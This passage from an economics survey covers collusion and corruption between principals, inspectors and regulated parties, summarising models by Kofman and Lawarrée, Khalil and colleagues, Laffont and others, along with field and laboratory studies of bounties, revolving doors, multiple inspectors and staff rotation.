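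Heavier penalties for the violation itself can also make collusion more expensive to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that a manager who has more to lose from a bad report will offer the auditor a larger bribe. It concludes that maximum deterrence is not desirable when managers and auditors can collude. This limits a common argument in the economics of crime, which favours very large penalties because they allow the state to check less often.

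For example, suppose a manager gains 48 by slacking, and an audit produces a bad finding for half of the managers who slack and a tenth of those who work hard. A penalty of 120 is just enough to deter slacking, since it costs a slacker 60 on average and a hard worker 12. The auditor needs a reward of 120 for each bad finding, or the manager could offer a larger bribe to suppress it. A penalty of 500 would not make managers work any harder, but the auditor's reward would have to increase to 500. Even if every manager works hard, the average reward per audit rises from 12 to 50. Shareholders collect as much in penalties as they pay in rewards, but they have to return the penalties to the managers as extra pay for the risk of a wrongful finding.

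Kofman and Lawarrée also consider both internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who are honest but expensive. The best contract may combine internal audits with random external ones. Suppose that an external audit costs 50 and always exposes a false report, and that an internal auditor caught filing one loses 360. If the shareholders order an external audit after one in four clean reports, a false report saves the manager 90 on average instead of 120. The internal auditor's expected loss is also 90, so no bribe can leave both better off. The shareholders pay an average of only 12.5 per clean report and do not need to reward the internal auditor.

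In a 1996 model by Kofman and Lawarrée, a principal who cannot tell honest inspectors from corrupt ones can do better by tolerating bribery when most inspectors are honest. Suppose a hidden violation costs the principal 160, and paying inspectors 80 for every proof of a violation would prevent any bribe. Without the reward, the principal loses an average of 80 per violation if half the inspectors are corrupt, the same as the reward would cost, but only 32 if one in five is.

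### Bounties and extortion

A bounty can also tempt an inspector to report violations that never took place. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*, compare two traffic offences. A corrupt police officer cannot get a sober driver convicted of drunk driving, because that requires hard evidence such as a blood test. But the officer's word may be enough to convict a driver of running a red light. If each conviction earns the officer 80 and costs the driver 100, the officer can threaten an innocent driver and demand anything between 80 and 100 to drop the matter. This is *extortion*, which benefits the inspector at the other party's expense, unlike a bribe, which benefits both.

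*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008), the later version of their paper, works out what a principal should do about both. In its model, an owner wants a worker to work hard. High output proves that the worker did, but low output could be due to laziness or bad luck, so the owner sends an inspector when output is low. The inspector finds proof of hard work, proof of laziness, or nothing. The evidence is "hard" for an inspector acting alone, who can hide it but not forge it. It is "soft" for the inspector and worker together, because they can forge proof of hard work, just as an officer and a drunk driver could swap a blood sample.

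Suppose that when output is low, the owner pays the worker 100 if there is proof of hard work and nothing otherwise. If the inspector finds no proof, the inspector and the worker can forge it and share the 100. The owner could prevent this by paying the inspector 100 for reporting no proof, but then an inspector who has found real proof could hide it and collect the 100, or demand money from the worker to report it.

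The owner can prevent both bribery and extortion by paying the worker 100 for an empty report as well, and the inspector nothing. But a lazy worker then receives 100 unless the inspector finds proof of laziness, so the worker has less reason to work hard.

Khalil and colleagues show that the owner usually does better to let the inspector and worker forge the proof. The owner pays 100 whether the proof is real or forged. If the inspector found nothing and the two split the money for forged proof equally, the worker keeps only 50, while a worker with real proof keeps the full 100. A lazy worker can never have real proof, so the difference of 50 encourages hard work. The bribe is a penalty the owner could not impose directly without inviting extortion.

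Extortion has the opposite effect, because it takes money from a worker who has done the right thing. Khalil and colleagues therefore conclude that the owner should always prevent extortion but may tolerate bribery when the evidence is soft. If the inspector and worker cannot forge evidence even by working together, the owner can reward the inspector only for incriminating proof. The inspector then gains nothing by hiding proof of hard work, so a threat to hide it is not credible. This is why extortion did not arise in Tirole's model.

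The case for tolerating bribery depends on how the two sides bargain. It disappears if the worker could keep the whole 100, because he would then pay no bribe and so suffer no penalty. It also disappears if the worker can appeal to an honest authority that is likely to punish extortion. Khalil and colleagues doubt that many poor countries have such an authority. They quote a study of colonial Burma, where people who had got what they wanted through bribery didn't complain, and officials suspected that those who did complain were acting out of malice.

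Other economists rank bribery and extortion differently. Khalil and colleagues report that in a 2001 model by Polinsky and Shavell, deterring bribery and allowing extortion can be best if inspectors rarely get the chance to frame innocent people. The model assumes that honest outside enforcers can catch corrupt inspectors. Khalil and colleagues also list Mookherjee and Png among those who have shown that allowing bribery may be optimal, although Mookherjee and Png themselves concluded that society should get rid of bribery.

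### Performance pay for tax collectors in Pakistan

Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested bounties in a large field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. Property tax there depends on facts that local officials know and their superiors can hardly check. For example, the tax on a rented home is ten times the tax on an owner-occupied one, so a landlord can save a great deal by bribing an inspector to record a rented home as owner-occupied.

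The province has 482 tax districts, called circles, each with a team of up to three officials. Public lotteries assigned 218 circles to one of three bonus schemes over two years, and the rest served mainly as a comparison group. In the simplest scheme, the team received between 20 and 40 percent of all revenue above a benchmark based on past collections. The second adjusted this bonus according to an independent survey of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. In the third, senior tax officials ranked the teams and could use their own judgement. Many officials in the experiment were able to double their salaries.

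Over the two years, revenue grew by about 41 percent in circles with bonuses and 28 percent in those without. The scheme that rewarded revenue alone did best, and the extra tax it raised exceeded the cost of its bonuses by 35 to 51 percent. The scheme that relied on senior officials' rankings had no clear effect on revenue and lost the government money.

Bribes also rose. Khan and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 properties and found that the going rate for a year's bribes was 594 rupees, or about a third, higher in circles with bonuses. Taxpayers there also said bribes were more frequent. These figures are approximate because the surveyors asked what the owner of a similar property would pay. In a pilot survey, few people had been willing to answer questions about their own bribes.

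Khan and colleagues explain both results with a bargaining model. The official receives a share r of any tax collected. For each rupee of tax that the two sides evade, the taxpayer bears a cost α and the official a cost β, for example from the risk of being caught. Both sides can gain from colluding as long as r + α + β is less than 1.

Suppose a property owes 1,000 rupees, α is 0.2, β is 0.3, and the two sides split the gain from collusion equally. Without a bonus, the bribe is 550. A 30 percent bonus raises the sum from 0.5 to 0.8, so they still collude, but the bribe rises to 700 because the taxpayer must cover part of the official's lost bonus. If α and β are both 0.4, the same bonus raises the sum from 0.8 to 1.1, so collusion ends and the taxpayer pays the full 1,000.

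The results fit this pattern. Most owners in the bonus circles paid no more tax than before but reported higher bribes. The extra revenue came from a small number of valuable properties that officials added to the register or reassessed. Officials did this for about 83 more properties per circle than in the comparison group. The owners of these properties paid much more tax but did not report the higher bribes. More than half of the newly registered properties dated from before the experiment, and Khan and colleagues think officials probably already knew about them.

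The experiment produced little sign of extortion. The surveyors measured properties themselves and found that the typical one was still under-taxed, while reassessed properties paid about the right amount. Taxpayers were no less satisfied on average than in the comparison group. Collectors may have refrained from extortion partly because the people they taxed were often more influential and could have them transferred. Given the same bonus, inspectors with more power over the people they inspect might have demanded money from the innocent.

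### A future job as a deferred bribe

Patent examiners in the United States decide which inventions deserve a patent, and many leave to work for the law firms that file the applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to the firm that hired them. They are unlikely to have picked the best applications, because the patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field.

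The same examiners were also more generous to firms that might have hired them. Their grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Unlike examiners who stayed at the patent office, they also favoured firms near the university they had attended, where they were more likely to look for work. They were most lenient in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were lower in quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that these results do not imply an explicit agreement, since a tacit understanding would produce the same results.

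A public job offer may work better than a secret bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, drop Tirole's assumption that both parties honor their side contract. In their model, a firm meets a new regulator in each period and can promise a reward for hiding evidence that its product is unsafe. If the reward is a bribe, later regulators cannot see whether the firm paid it, so the firm has no reason to pay once it has the report. The regulator foresees this and reports honestly. Paying in advance does not help, because the regulator can keep the money and still report the truth. But everyone can see whom the firm hires, so a firm that breaks its promise of a job to one regulator will lose the cooperation of all later ones.

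The largest reward a firm can credibly promise depends on how much it values future cases. In the simplest version of the model, where regulators can always hide the evidence, the firm can promise up to δ × q × G in extra salary. G is what the firm gains when a regulator hides evidence, q is the share of cases in which there is evidence to hide, and δ is the value of the next case relative to the present one. If G is 100, q is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, the firm can promise 45. A firm that rarely deals with the agency might have a δ of 0.2, and could then promise only 10. If a regulator needs 15 to make up for the effort or guilt of hiding evidence, the firm offering 10 cannot win anyone over. To outbid the firm offering 45, the government would have to offer a bonus of 30 (45 − 15) for unfavourable evidence.

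Many governments impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the industry they regulated. This makes the promised job less valuable and so reduces the bonus needed to keep officials honest. But Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their findings are not enough to justify such a rule. The rule might discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder even if it also biases them. De Chiara and Schwarz add that industry loses the officials' expertise during the period, and that a period of the wrong length can leave the firm, the officials and the public worse off.

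Some evidence supports the view that firms hire officials for their ability. Kempf, cited by De Chiara and Schwarz, found that the more accurate credit analysts at Moody's were more likely to get jobs with the banks that underwrote the securities. Another study found that Brazilian health officials who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had, if anything, enforced the law more aggressively, though those who went on to work in Washington tended to be more lenient. These results may differ from those at the patent office because the employers want different things. A law firm that defends companies against the commission can use someone who knows how to win such cases, whereas a firm that files patents benefits directly from a lenient examiner.

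Brezis (2023), in *Should We Regulate the Revolving Door of Regulators?*, would allow regulators to take jobs with firms they regulated even if their behaviour is unethical, as long as it is not illegal. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, however, a firm can capture its regulators without any agreement a court could punish. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer to ban officials from working for the firm unless they produced evidence against it. This removes the reward for silence and gives officials a reason to look for evidence. The United States already has a similar rule for procurement officials, who may not accept pay from a contractor for a limited time after awarding it a contract above a certain size.

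A conditional ban excludes even honest officials if they had nothing to report, and it works only where it is clear which decisions favoured the firm. A firm that wants to hire its regulator might neglect safety so that the regulator has something to find. If officials can invent evidence, the ban encourages extortion just as a bounty does, so De Chiara and Schwarz would let firms appeal to other experts. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that firms that can no longer offer jobs may pay bribes instead if they can enforce the deal, so a government that restricts its officials' careers also needs to watch more closely for cash payments.

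## Can several inspectors keep one another honest?

A principal who distrusts an inspector can send a second one to check the first. But the second may take bribes too, so the principal would need a third to check the second, and so on without end. The external auditors described earlier stopped this regress only because Kofman and Lawarrée assumed they were honest. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) assume instead that every available inspector is corruptible. They propose that the principal send two inspectors and let each profit from exposing the other.

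### Two inspectors, one firm

Suppose a firm stands to gain 100 from a false report. The principal sends two inspectors at the same time, and both learn the truth and obtain evidence that the principal can verify. The firm offers each inspector a bribe B to report that nothing is wrong, and each reports without knowing what the other has done. If the reports disagree, the honest inspector can prove the truth and receives a reward R, while the liar suffers a penalty P. If the reports agree, neither inspector is rewarded or penalized. The table shows what the inspectors gain beyond their normal wages, with inspector 1's gain first.

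| | Inspector 2 tells the truth | Inspector 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 tells the truth | 0, 0 | R, B − P |
| Inspector 1 lies | B − P, R | B, B |

An inspector who expects the other to be honest gets 0 for telling the truth and B − P for lying, so lying is no better if P ≥ B. An inspector who expects the other to lie gets R for telling the truth and B for lying, so telling the truth is better if R > B. When both conditions hold, neither inspector has a reason to lie, whatever the other does.

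The firm needs both inspectors to lie and will not spend more than 100 in total, so it can offer each of them at most 50. If it offers one more, it has less left for the other, who then has even more reason to refuse. The penalty must therefore be at least 50 and the reward more than 50. With both set at 60, an inspector gets 60 instead of 50 by exposing a lying colleague, and would lose 10 by lying alongside an honest one. The two would be better off if both lied and kept 50 each, but each does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after the story of two suspects who both confess although both would gain if neither did.

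The principal pays the reward only when the inspectors' reports conflict. Honest reports never conflict, so the reward, unlike a bounty, costs the principal nothing as long as the scheme works. Suppose each inspector costs 20 to employ and a bribe is worth as much to the inspector as it costs the inspected party. A single inspector would need a bounty of 100 to hand over the proof, so the principal would spend 120 to recover 100. With two inspectors, the principal would spend 40 to recover the same amount.

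The reward cannot be higher than the firm's stake, or the firm could arrange for one inspector to expose it and then share the reward. The penalty doesn't have to be a fine. Kofman and Lawarrée mention punishments from loss of face to imprisonment. They think the likely reason principals don't use such an effective scheme more often is the cost of doubling the number of inspectors.

### Sending the second inspector only sometimes

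To save money, the principal could send one inspector first and a second only after some of the clean reports. Kofman and Lawarrée find that a heavier penalty may not make up for the less frequent checks, depending on what the inspectors know about their own position.

Suppose the principal sends a second inspector after half of all clean reports, with a reward of 90 and a penalty of 250. If the principal never tells inspectors whether they are first or second, two outcomes are possible. If everybody expects other inspectors to be honest, a bribe carries an expected penalty of 125, and nobody takes one. If everybody expects other inspectors to take bribes, nobody expects to be exposed, so the size of the penalty no longer matters.

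In that case, an inspector arriving at the firm has a two-thirds chance of being first and a one-third chance of being second. Refusing the bribe earns the reward of 90 only if a colleague has already lied, so refusing is worth 90 / 3 = 30 on average. The firm always pays one bribe and has a 50% chance of paying a second, for an average of 1.5 bribes, so it can afford up to about 67 for each. Any bribe between 30 and 67 leaves the firm and both inspectors better off than honesty would, at the principal's expense, so Kofman and Lawarrée expect this outcome to prevail.

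The principal could instead always tell inspectors their position. An inspector who knows that he is second also knows that the first one lied, and will want at least 90 to keep quiet. The first inspector can see that the firm will be able to buy the second, so he has nothing to fear and will accept a small bribe, say 5. The firm spends at most 95 to protect 100.

What works is to tell the second inspector *sometimes*, and not to let the firm know whether he has been told. Suppose the principal tells half of them. The firm then has three ways to bribe, and all of them fail:

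- It can offer 90 to every inspector. This costs 1.5 × 90 = 135 on average, more than the stake.
- It can offer everyone less than 90 and hope that no informed inspector arrives. One arrives a quarter of the time, refuses, and exposes the lie. The firm therefore keeps only 75 on average and pays 1.25 bribes, so it can offer at most 60. An uninformed inspector now wants at least 68: 50 to cover the expected penalty, and 18 for the expected reward that he gives up.
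- It can offer a small bribe to the first inspector and 90 to the second. But if a small offer convinced inspectors that they were first, the firm would be tempted to make the same offer to the second. To remove this temptation it would have to pay the first inspector at least 80, which brings the expected total to 125.

When the stake is V and the principal sends the second inspector with probability γ and informs that inspector with probability ξ, the scheme works only if the reward R exceeds both V / (1 + γ − ξγ) and [V − (V + P)ξγ] / [γ(1 − ξ)], where P is the penalty. The first condition rules out different bribes for the two inspectors, and the second rules out equal bribes smaller than the reward. The penalty must be much heavier when checks are rarer. If the principal sends a second inspector after only one clean report in ten and still informs half of them, the reward must be about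 96 and the penalty more than 1,800.

Kofman and Lawarrée suggest using the scheme where outsiders cannot do the checking. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is not allowed to release tax returns outside the Treasury Department, which makes it almost impossible for an outsider to investigate suspected bribery at the IRS.

### How the scheme can fail

This works only if the two inspectors can't enforce a deal with each other. A promise that both will lie doesn't change the outcome, because each still gains by breaking it. But if they can also pay or punish one another, they will behave like a single inspector. In the example with a reward and penalty of 60, they collect 100 in bribes if both lie. If one exposes the other, the first earns the reward while the second keeps the bribe but pays the penalty, so together they get only 60 + 50 − 60 = 50. The principal would have to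 pay them 100 in total for the truth, as with one inspector.

Kofman and Lawarrée think a government or large company can prevent such contact because it has many inspectors to choose from. But Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, calls it naive to assume that people who compete for a principal's rewards will not collude, although most research on such schemes assumes this. He adds, however, that the principal can make deals between inspectors harder to reach by keeping them unsure of what their colleagues know.

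Repeated encounters also make collusion more likely. An inspector who exposes a colleague receives 60 instead of 50 today, but may lose 50 in every later case if the colleague stops cooperating. If the next case matters even a sixth as much as the present one, silence is the better choice. Increasing the reward to 100 raises this threshold only to one half. A principal can rotate inspectors so that the same pair seldom works together again.

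The scheme also needs evidence that the principal can check. If two inspectors disagree and neither offers such evidence, the principal cannot tell whom to reward. If it always believes the accuser, an inspector can collect the reward by framing an innocent firm and an honest colleague. If it punishes both for disagreeing, two dishonest inspectors can avoid punishment by giving the same false report.

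Even when one inspector produces hard evidence, the principal can be sure that another who reported nothing lied only if inspectors never miss anything. If each overlooks the evidence one time in ten, an honest inspector will sometimes file a clean report that a colleague disproves, and the principal will be unable to tell that inspector from one who took a bribe. If the penalty for a disproved report were prison, few people would accept the job.

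Finally, the reward has to be more than half of what the firm would pay. If the stake is 300 and the principal believes it is 100, the firm can offer each of the two inspectors 150, and a reward of 60 will not stop them. Adding inspectors helps because the firm has to divide the same sum among more people. With six inspectors, it could offer only 50 each, which is less than the reward. But every additional inspector needs a salary, and the stake may be far too large for this to work.

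### Regulators who each know too little

Kofman and Lawarrée's inspectors both know everything about the firm, but a principal can also try to limit what each inspector knows. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and sources of information among several corruptible regulators can leave each with less power to strike harmful deals.

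One reason is that a regulator who sees only part of a company's business does not know how much the regulator's silence is worth to the company. Suppose a company sells gas and electricity, and the electricity regulator's silence is worth 100 to it if its gas costs are low, but only 40 if they are high. A regulator who supervised both businesses would know which amount to ask for. One who sees only the electricity business can ask for no more than 40 and still be certain that the company will agree. The government then needs a smaller reward to keep that regulator honest. Laffont and Martimort's result applies to offers of this kind, which the company will accept whatever its costs are.

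Laffont later worked out a simpler case with Mathieu Meleu, in which two regulators use different methods to look for proof of the same fact. Each decides whether to seek a bribe before learning what the other has found. If the second regulator has the proof and reports it, the firm will not pay the first for silence, which would be worthless. When one regulator reports honestly, the other can therefore earn less from bribes.

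The savings can be large. As in the earlier example, suppose the stake is 100, a bribe of 100 is worth 80 to the person who receives it, and each method finds proof at a good plant with probability 0.6. The table shows the principal's expected cost at such a plant, excluding basic salaries.

| | Honest regulators | One corruptible regulator using both methods | Two corruptible regulators, one method each |
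|---|---|---|---|
| The methods succeed or fail independently | 16 | 83.2 | 54.4 |
| The methods always give the same result | 40 | 88 | 40 |

When the methods are independent, at least one succeeds in 84 percent of cases, and a single regulator must be paid 80 each time. With two regulators, the principal can pay 80 to one who alone brings proof and nothing when both do, which happens 36 percent of the time. This saves 0.36 × 80 = 28.8 on average. It also prevents both regulators from hiding their evidence, since if either expected the other to hide it, they could earn 80 by presenting their own.

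If the methods always give the same result, a regulator with proof knows that the other has it too. Neither can sell its silence to the firm, so the principal pays no more for the truth than it would with honest regulators. In the example, this pair costs less than the pair with independent methods, even though it misses more evidence. The lower cost would be a poor reason to choose two inspectors with the same blind spots if the firm could find out what those were.

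The whole saving depends on keeping the regulators apart until they have decided what to do. If they can compare findings first, each will want 40 when both have the proof, and the total returns to 80. While they are kept apart, the principal can also afford to give firms stronger incentives to cut costs, because each unit of rent requires less spending on rewards.

Real agencies overlap in ways that resemble this design. In 1914, the US Congress created the Federal Trade Commission and gave it much the same power to enforce competition law as the Department of Justice already had. The official reason was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, point out that a new bureau inside the department would have solved that problem. They cite the historical argument that Congress wanted more control over competition policy after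 controversial court decisions, and suggest that it may have used competition between agencies to limit the discretion of each. This interpretation of Congress's motives offers little evidence on whether companies found the two agencies harder to capture than one.

### Before and after an accident

A government can also divide the work by time. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) studies a firm whose carelessness may cause an accident. One agency can inspect the firm's safety precautions beforehand, and the same agency or another can investigate if an accident happens. At both stages, the agency checks whether the firm took enough care, and it can be corrupt.

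The argument depends on large bribes being harder to hide than small ones. Suppose that hiding a bribe of b wastes b²/200 and that an accident happens half the time. An agency that handles both stages can collect 50 whether or not there is an accident, and it keeps 37.5. If an agency only inspects beforehand, an independent investigator might uncover the payment after an accident, so the agency can safely collect only when there is no accident. To keep the average bribe at 50, the firm has to pay 100 half the time. Hiding each of these larger bribes wastes 50, which leaves the inspector with an average of 25. A government that separates the two jobs can therefore keep the first inspector honest with a smaller reward.

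Hiriart and colleagues find that separation also makes it worthwhile to monitor more, both before and after accidents, because honest monitoring costs less. Their example is Canada's Department of Transport, which set safety standards for aviation, licensed airlines and crews, ran airports and air traffic control, and for many years also investigated crashes. Concern about its closeness to the industry led the government to create an independent Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite when it merged the office that guided safety policy at its nuclear sites with the one that oversaw safety there. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that the merger was wise, but they rely on their model and do not compare safety before and after either change.

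### What separation costs

The most obvious cost of separation is a second set of salaries. In the example with independent methods, separation saves 28.8 per good plant, so it is not worthwhile if a second regulator costs more than that. The expected saving shrinks if the regulators may collude, and falls to 14.4 if they do so half the time.

Two agencies may also fail to coordinate, for example when one regulates gas and the other electricity and a decision about one affects the other. Laffont regards it as an empirical question whether better incentives make up for this. Even when inspectors are honest, requiring approval from two of them can block more safe plants. Suppose each wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous plants and wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe ones. If a plant needs both approvals and the inspectors' mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of dangerous plants pass,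 but 19 percent of safe ones fail.

Several corrupt officials may do more damage than one. Hiriart and colleagues cite a 1993 model by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which a firm has to satisfy several officials and each sets a bribe without considering the others. Their combined demands are too high, just as several toll collectors on one road might charge enough between them to drive the traffic away. Hiriart and colleagues accept that this may describe countries with weak institutions. But they object that the model treats the size of the stake as fixed and leaves out the government's response, since a government that expects bribery can change both its inspectors' rewards and the rules for the firm.

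Laffont finds that the countries with the most to gain from dividing regulation between separate regulators are often the least able to do it. Bribery is easier where auditing is poor, so separate regulators would save a government more money there, but they can also collude with each other more easily. Trained staff are scarce in these countries, and the taxes that pay for them do more economic harm. Laffont also reports an argument that specialised regulators are easier to bribe than those with a wider remit. He advises poor countries to start with fairly centralised regulation of technically difficult industries such as telecommunications, and to divide it as expertise grows. He also expects political resistance, since a governing majority that shares in the firm's profits has less interest in paying for a second regulator to reduce them.

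### Inspectors who check each other's work

An organisation that is short of money may have the people under inspection inspect one another. Laffont and Meleu (1997), in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design*, study two agents who can each report on the other. Such agents can collude without money by exchanging favourable reports. They find that the principal may be worse off when the two agents know more about each other, and may do better to give up one of the two checks or bring in a third party.

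*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, by Ichihashi, Li and Zou, shows that mutual checking can fail even without any deal, because people may not bother to do the work. Suppose a manager gives Anna and Ben one question each, with two possible answers. Finding the right answer takes effort that costs 10, but either of them could simply guess. The manager cannot check their answers directly, but she knows the answer to a related question. That answer matches the correct answer to Anna's question 90 percent of the time, and the correct answers to Anna's and Ben's questions match 90 percent of the time.

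The cheapest contract that could get both to work pays Anna 25 if all three answers agree, and Ben 25 if his answer agrees with Anna's. This costs 42.75 on average. If each expects the other to work, both will. But if Anna guesses, Ben has an even chance of matching her whatever he does, so he will guess too. And if Ben guesses, working raises Anna's chance of the bonus only from 25 to 45 percent, which is worth 5 to her, half of what the effort costs. Both may therefore guess because each expects the other to.

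The simultaneous inspectors in Kofman and Lawarrée's model avoid this problem because their principal rewards disagreement. An inspector with verifiable proof gains most when the other lies. When nobody can verify an answer, the manager can only reward agreement, and Anna's agreement with Ben is worth little unless Ben has done his work.

Ichihashi, Li and Zou remove the bad outcome by making authority run in one direction, from the manager to Anna to Ben. The manager pays Anna slightly more than 25 for matching the manager's own answer and ignores Ben's. Anna now gains from working whatever Ben does. Ben can rely on this, so the manager can safely pay him for matching Anna. The total cost rises to just over 45. The manager could instead compare Ben's answer with her own, but their questions are less closely related, so the total would be about 48. With more people, the best arrangement extends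 this into the chain of monitors described earlier.

This chain stops the regress because it starts from something the principal knows without relying on anyone. It also makes people easier to monitor when their work is close to the principal's expertise. Managers therefore have a reason to concentrate their staff on familiar questions and leave unfamiliar ones unexplored.

Confidential random assignment can reduce both problems. Suppose that in 1 percent of cases the manager secretly gives Ben the same question as Anna. Ben can see that his question is unusual, and he works because he is paid for matching the manager's own answer. Anna cannot tell whether Ben has her question. If he does, she receives 2,000 for matching his answer, and otherwise she receives nothing. Guessing would halve her chance of the bonus and lose her about 10 on average, which is just enough to make her work every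 time. The manager does the same with the roles reversed. As shared questions become rarer and the bonuses larger, the total cost falls towards 40, even though Anna and Ben nearly always work on different questions. The scheme requires secrecy, a manager who can afford an occasional payment of 2,000, and staff willing to work for a small chance of receiving it.

Ichihashi, Li and Zou leave collusion out of their model but expect bribes between evaluators to be the harder case, and the example with the chain shows why. Ben could guess and then pay Anna to report the same answer. If she has found a different one, changing it lowers her chance of matching the manager from 90 to 10 percent and costs her 20 on average. Ben gains 25, so he can afford to cover her loss. To stop this, the manager would have to raise Anna's bonus from 25 to more than 31. In a longer chain, each person's bonus would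 have to be at least a quarter larger than the next person's down, so with ten people the bonus at the top would be about 186.

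## Do rotation and secrecy prevent corrupt deals?

The parties to a side contract cannot ask a court to enforce it. If a factory promises an inspector a favour next month for hiding a violation today, it can save money by breaking the promise once the inspector has filed a clean report. It may still keep its promise because it expects to need the same inspector again, because it feels obliged to, or because both sides fear a go-between who has guaranteed the deal. The principal can remove the first of these reasons by rotating inspectors, and can use secrecy to stop the two sides from agreeing on a price.

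### How long must a posting last?

Suppose a false report is worth 100 to the factory on every visit, and the chance that the same inspector will make the next visit is s. The factory promises the inspector a reward R after each false report, and an inspector who isn't paid reports honestly from then on. Paying costs the factory R now, but it can then expect s / (1 − s) further visits from this inspector, each worth 100 − R. It therefore keeps its promise only if R is no more than 100 × s.

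| Average number of visits in a posting | Chance that the inspector returns | Largest reward the factory can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90 |
| 4 | 75% | 75 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

An inspector who wants 60 to make up for the risk of getting caught would accept the promise in a posting of four visits but not in one of two. If everyone knows when the posting will end, the deal may fail even in a long posting. The factory has no reason to pay after the last visit, so the inspector will report honestly on that visit whatever happened before. The factory then has no reason to pay after the second-last visit either, and the same argument applies back to the first. But Tirole cites work showing that people can keep cooperating despite a known end date if they are unsure about each other's motives.

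Tirole saw several practices as ways to keep relationships short. Members of the French *grands corps*, elite bodies of civil servants, move between organisations and have secure jobs and pay, so they depend little on the people they work with at any one time. Companies hire consultants who will soon leave, and academic journals conceal referees' names from authors. These practices fit the theory but hardly prove it, since organisations also move people around to relieve boredom and teach them new things.

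Rotation does not help if the two sides can exchange the favour and the payment on the spot. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, assume that the inspector destroys the evidence in front of the criminal, so neither has to trust the other. Rotation also does little against a reward that later inspectors can observe. The firm in De Chiara and Schwarz's model meets a new regulator every time, yet it keeps its promises of jobs because future regulators are watching. Tirole says that a sense of honour, social custom or reluctance to hurt someone face to face can lead people to keep a deal even in a short relationship.

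*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) mentions a 1999 paper by Martimort that derives the costs of side contracts from repeated dealings.

### Rotation in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts at particular risk of corruption. Abbink tested the idea on University of Bonn students in *Staff Rotation* (1999 working paper, published as an article in 2004). Half the students played firms and half played public officials, but the instructions never mentioned bribery.

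In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. The corrupt decision also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

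Abbink compared 18 pairs who stayed together for the whole game with 54 participants whom the computer matched anew in every round.

| | Fixed pairs | New match every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of decisions that were corrupt | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| How much more firms offered after a corrupt decision than after an honest one | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Rotation reduced bribes by almost half and corrupt decisions by two thirds. Officials under rotation were about as likely to accept a bribe of a given size, but less likely to do anything in return. Firms in fixed pairs could reward a helpful official in the next round, and the last row suggests that they did.

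Some bribery continued among strangers, although an official who had already received the money could earn 6 talers more by deciding honestly. Abbink gives the choice of Olympic host cities as a real example of bribery without a continuing relationship. The fixed pairs knew the game would end after 30 rounds, so if they had reasoned backwards from the last round, as the theory assumes, they would not have exchanged bribes either.

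Later experiments broadly support Abbink's result but differ on who changes their behaviour. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, participants playing officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate a bribe when they were dealing with strangers. The German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to doing what they were paid for. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. Firms in this experiment did not have to worry that an official would take the money and do nothing, so rotation must also be able to reduce bribery in some other way.

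These experiments provide evidence about bribery but little about the leniency that can develop when an inspector gets to know the people at a site. Abbink's participants sat behind curtains and never learned whom they were playing with, so even the fixed pairs had little chance to become friends. An inspector who overlooks a violation out of sympathy doesn't need to expect a reward, so the threat of a transfer may have no effect until the transfer happens.

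Evidence from real agencies is harder to interpret. Abbink notes that nobody can measure corruption reliably before and after a reform, and that governments usually act after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway. Gujarat later assigned auditors to plants at random, but it changed how they were paid at the same time. Customs services also rotate officials between offices. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reports estimates that some developing countries lose 30 percent or more of their customs revenue to corruption, which is a reason to try rotation but not evidence that it works.

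### The price of a newcomer

A newly posted official needs time to learn the job and doesn't know the history of the people under inspection. Abbink points out that the agency also has to pay for more training, and probably higher salaries, because officials who must be able to fill several posts need a broader education. Tirole similarly notes that consultants are expensive and often have limited access to the facts. Frequent moves can have benefits besides preventing bribes. Ortner and Chassang cite Ohio's environmental agency, which rotated its staff in 2014 partly to make standards more uniform and give inspectors wider experience.

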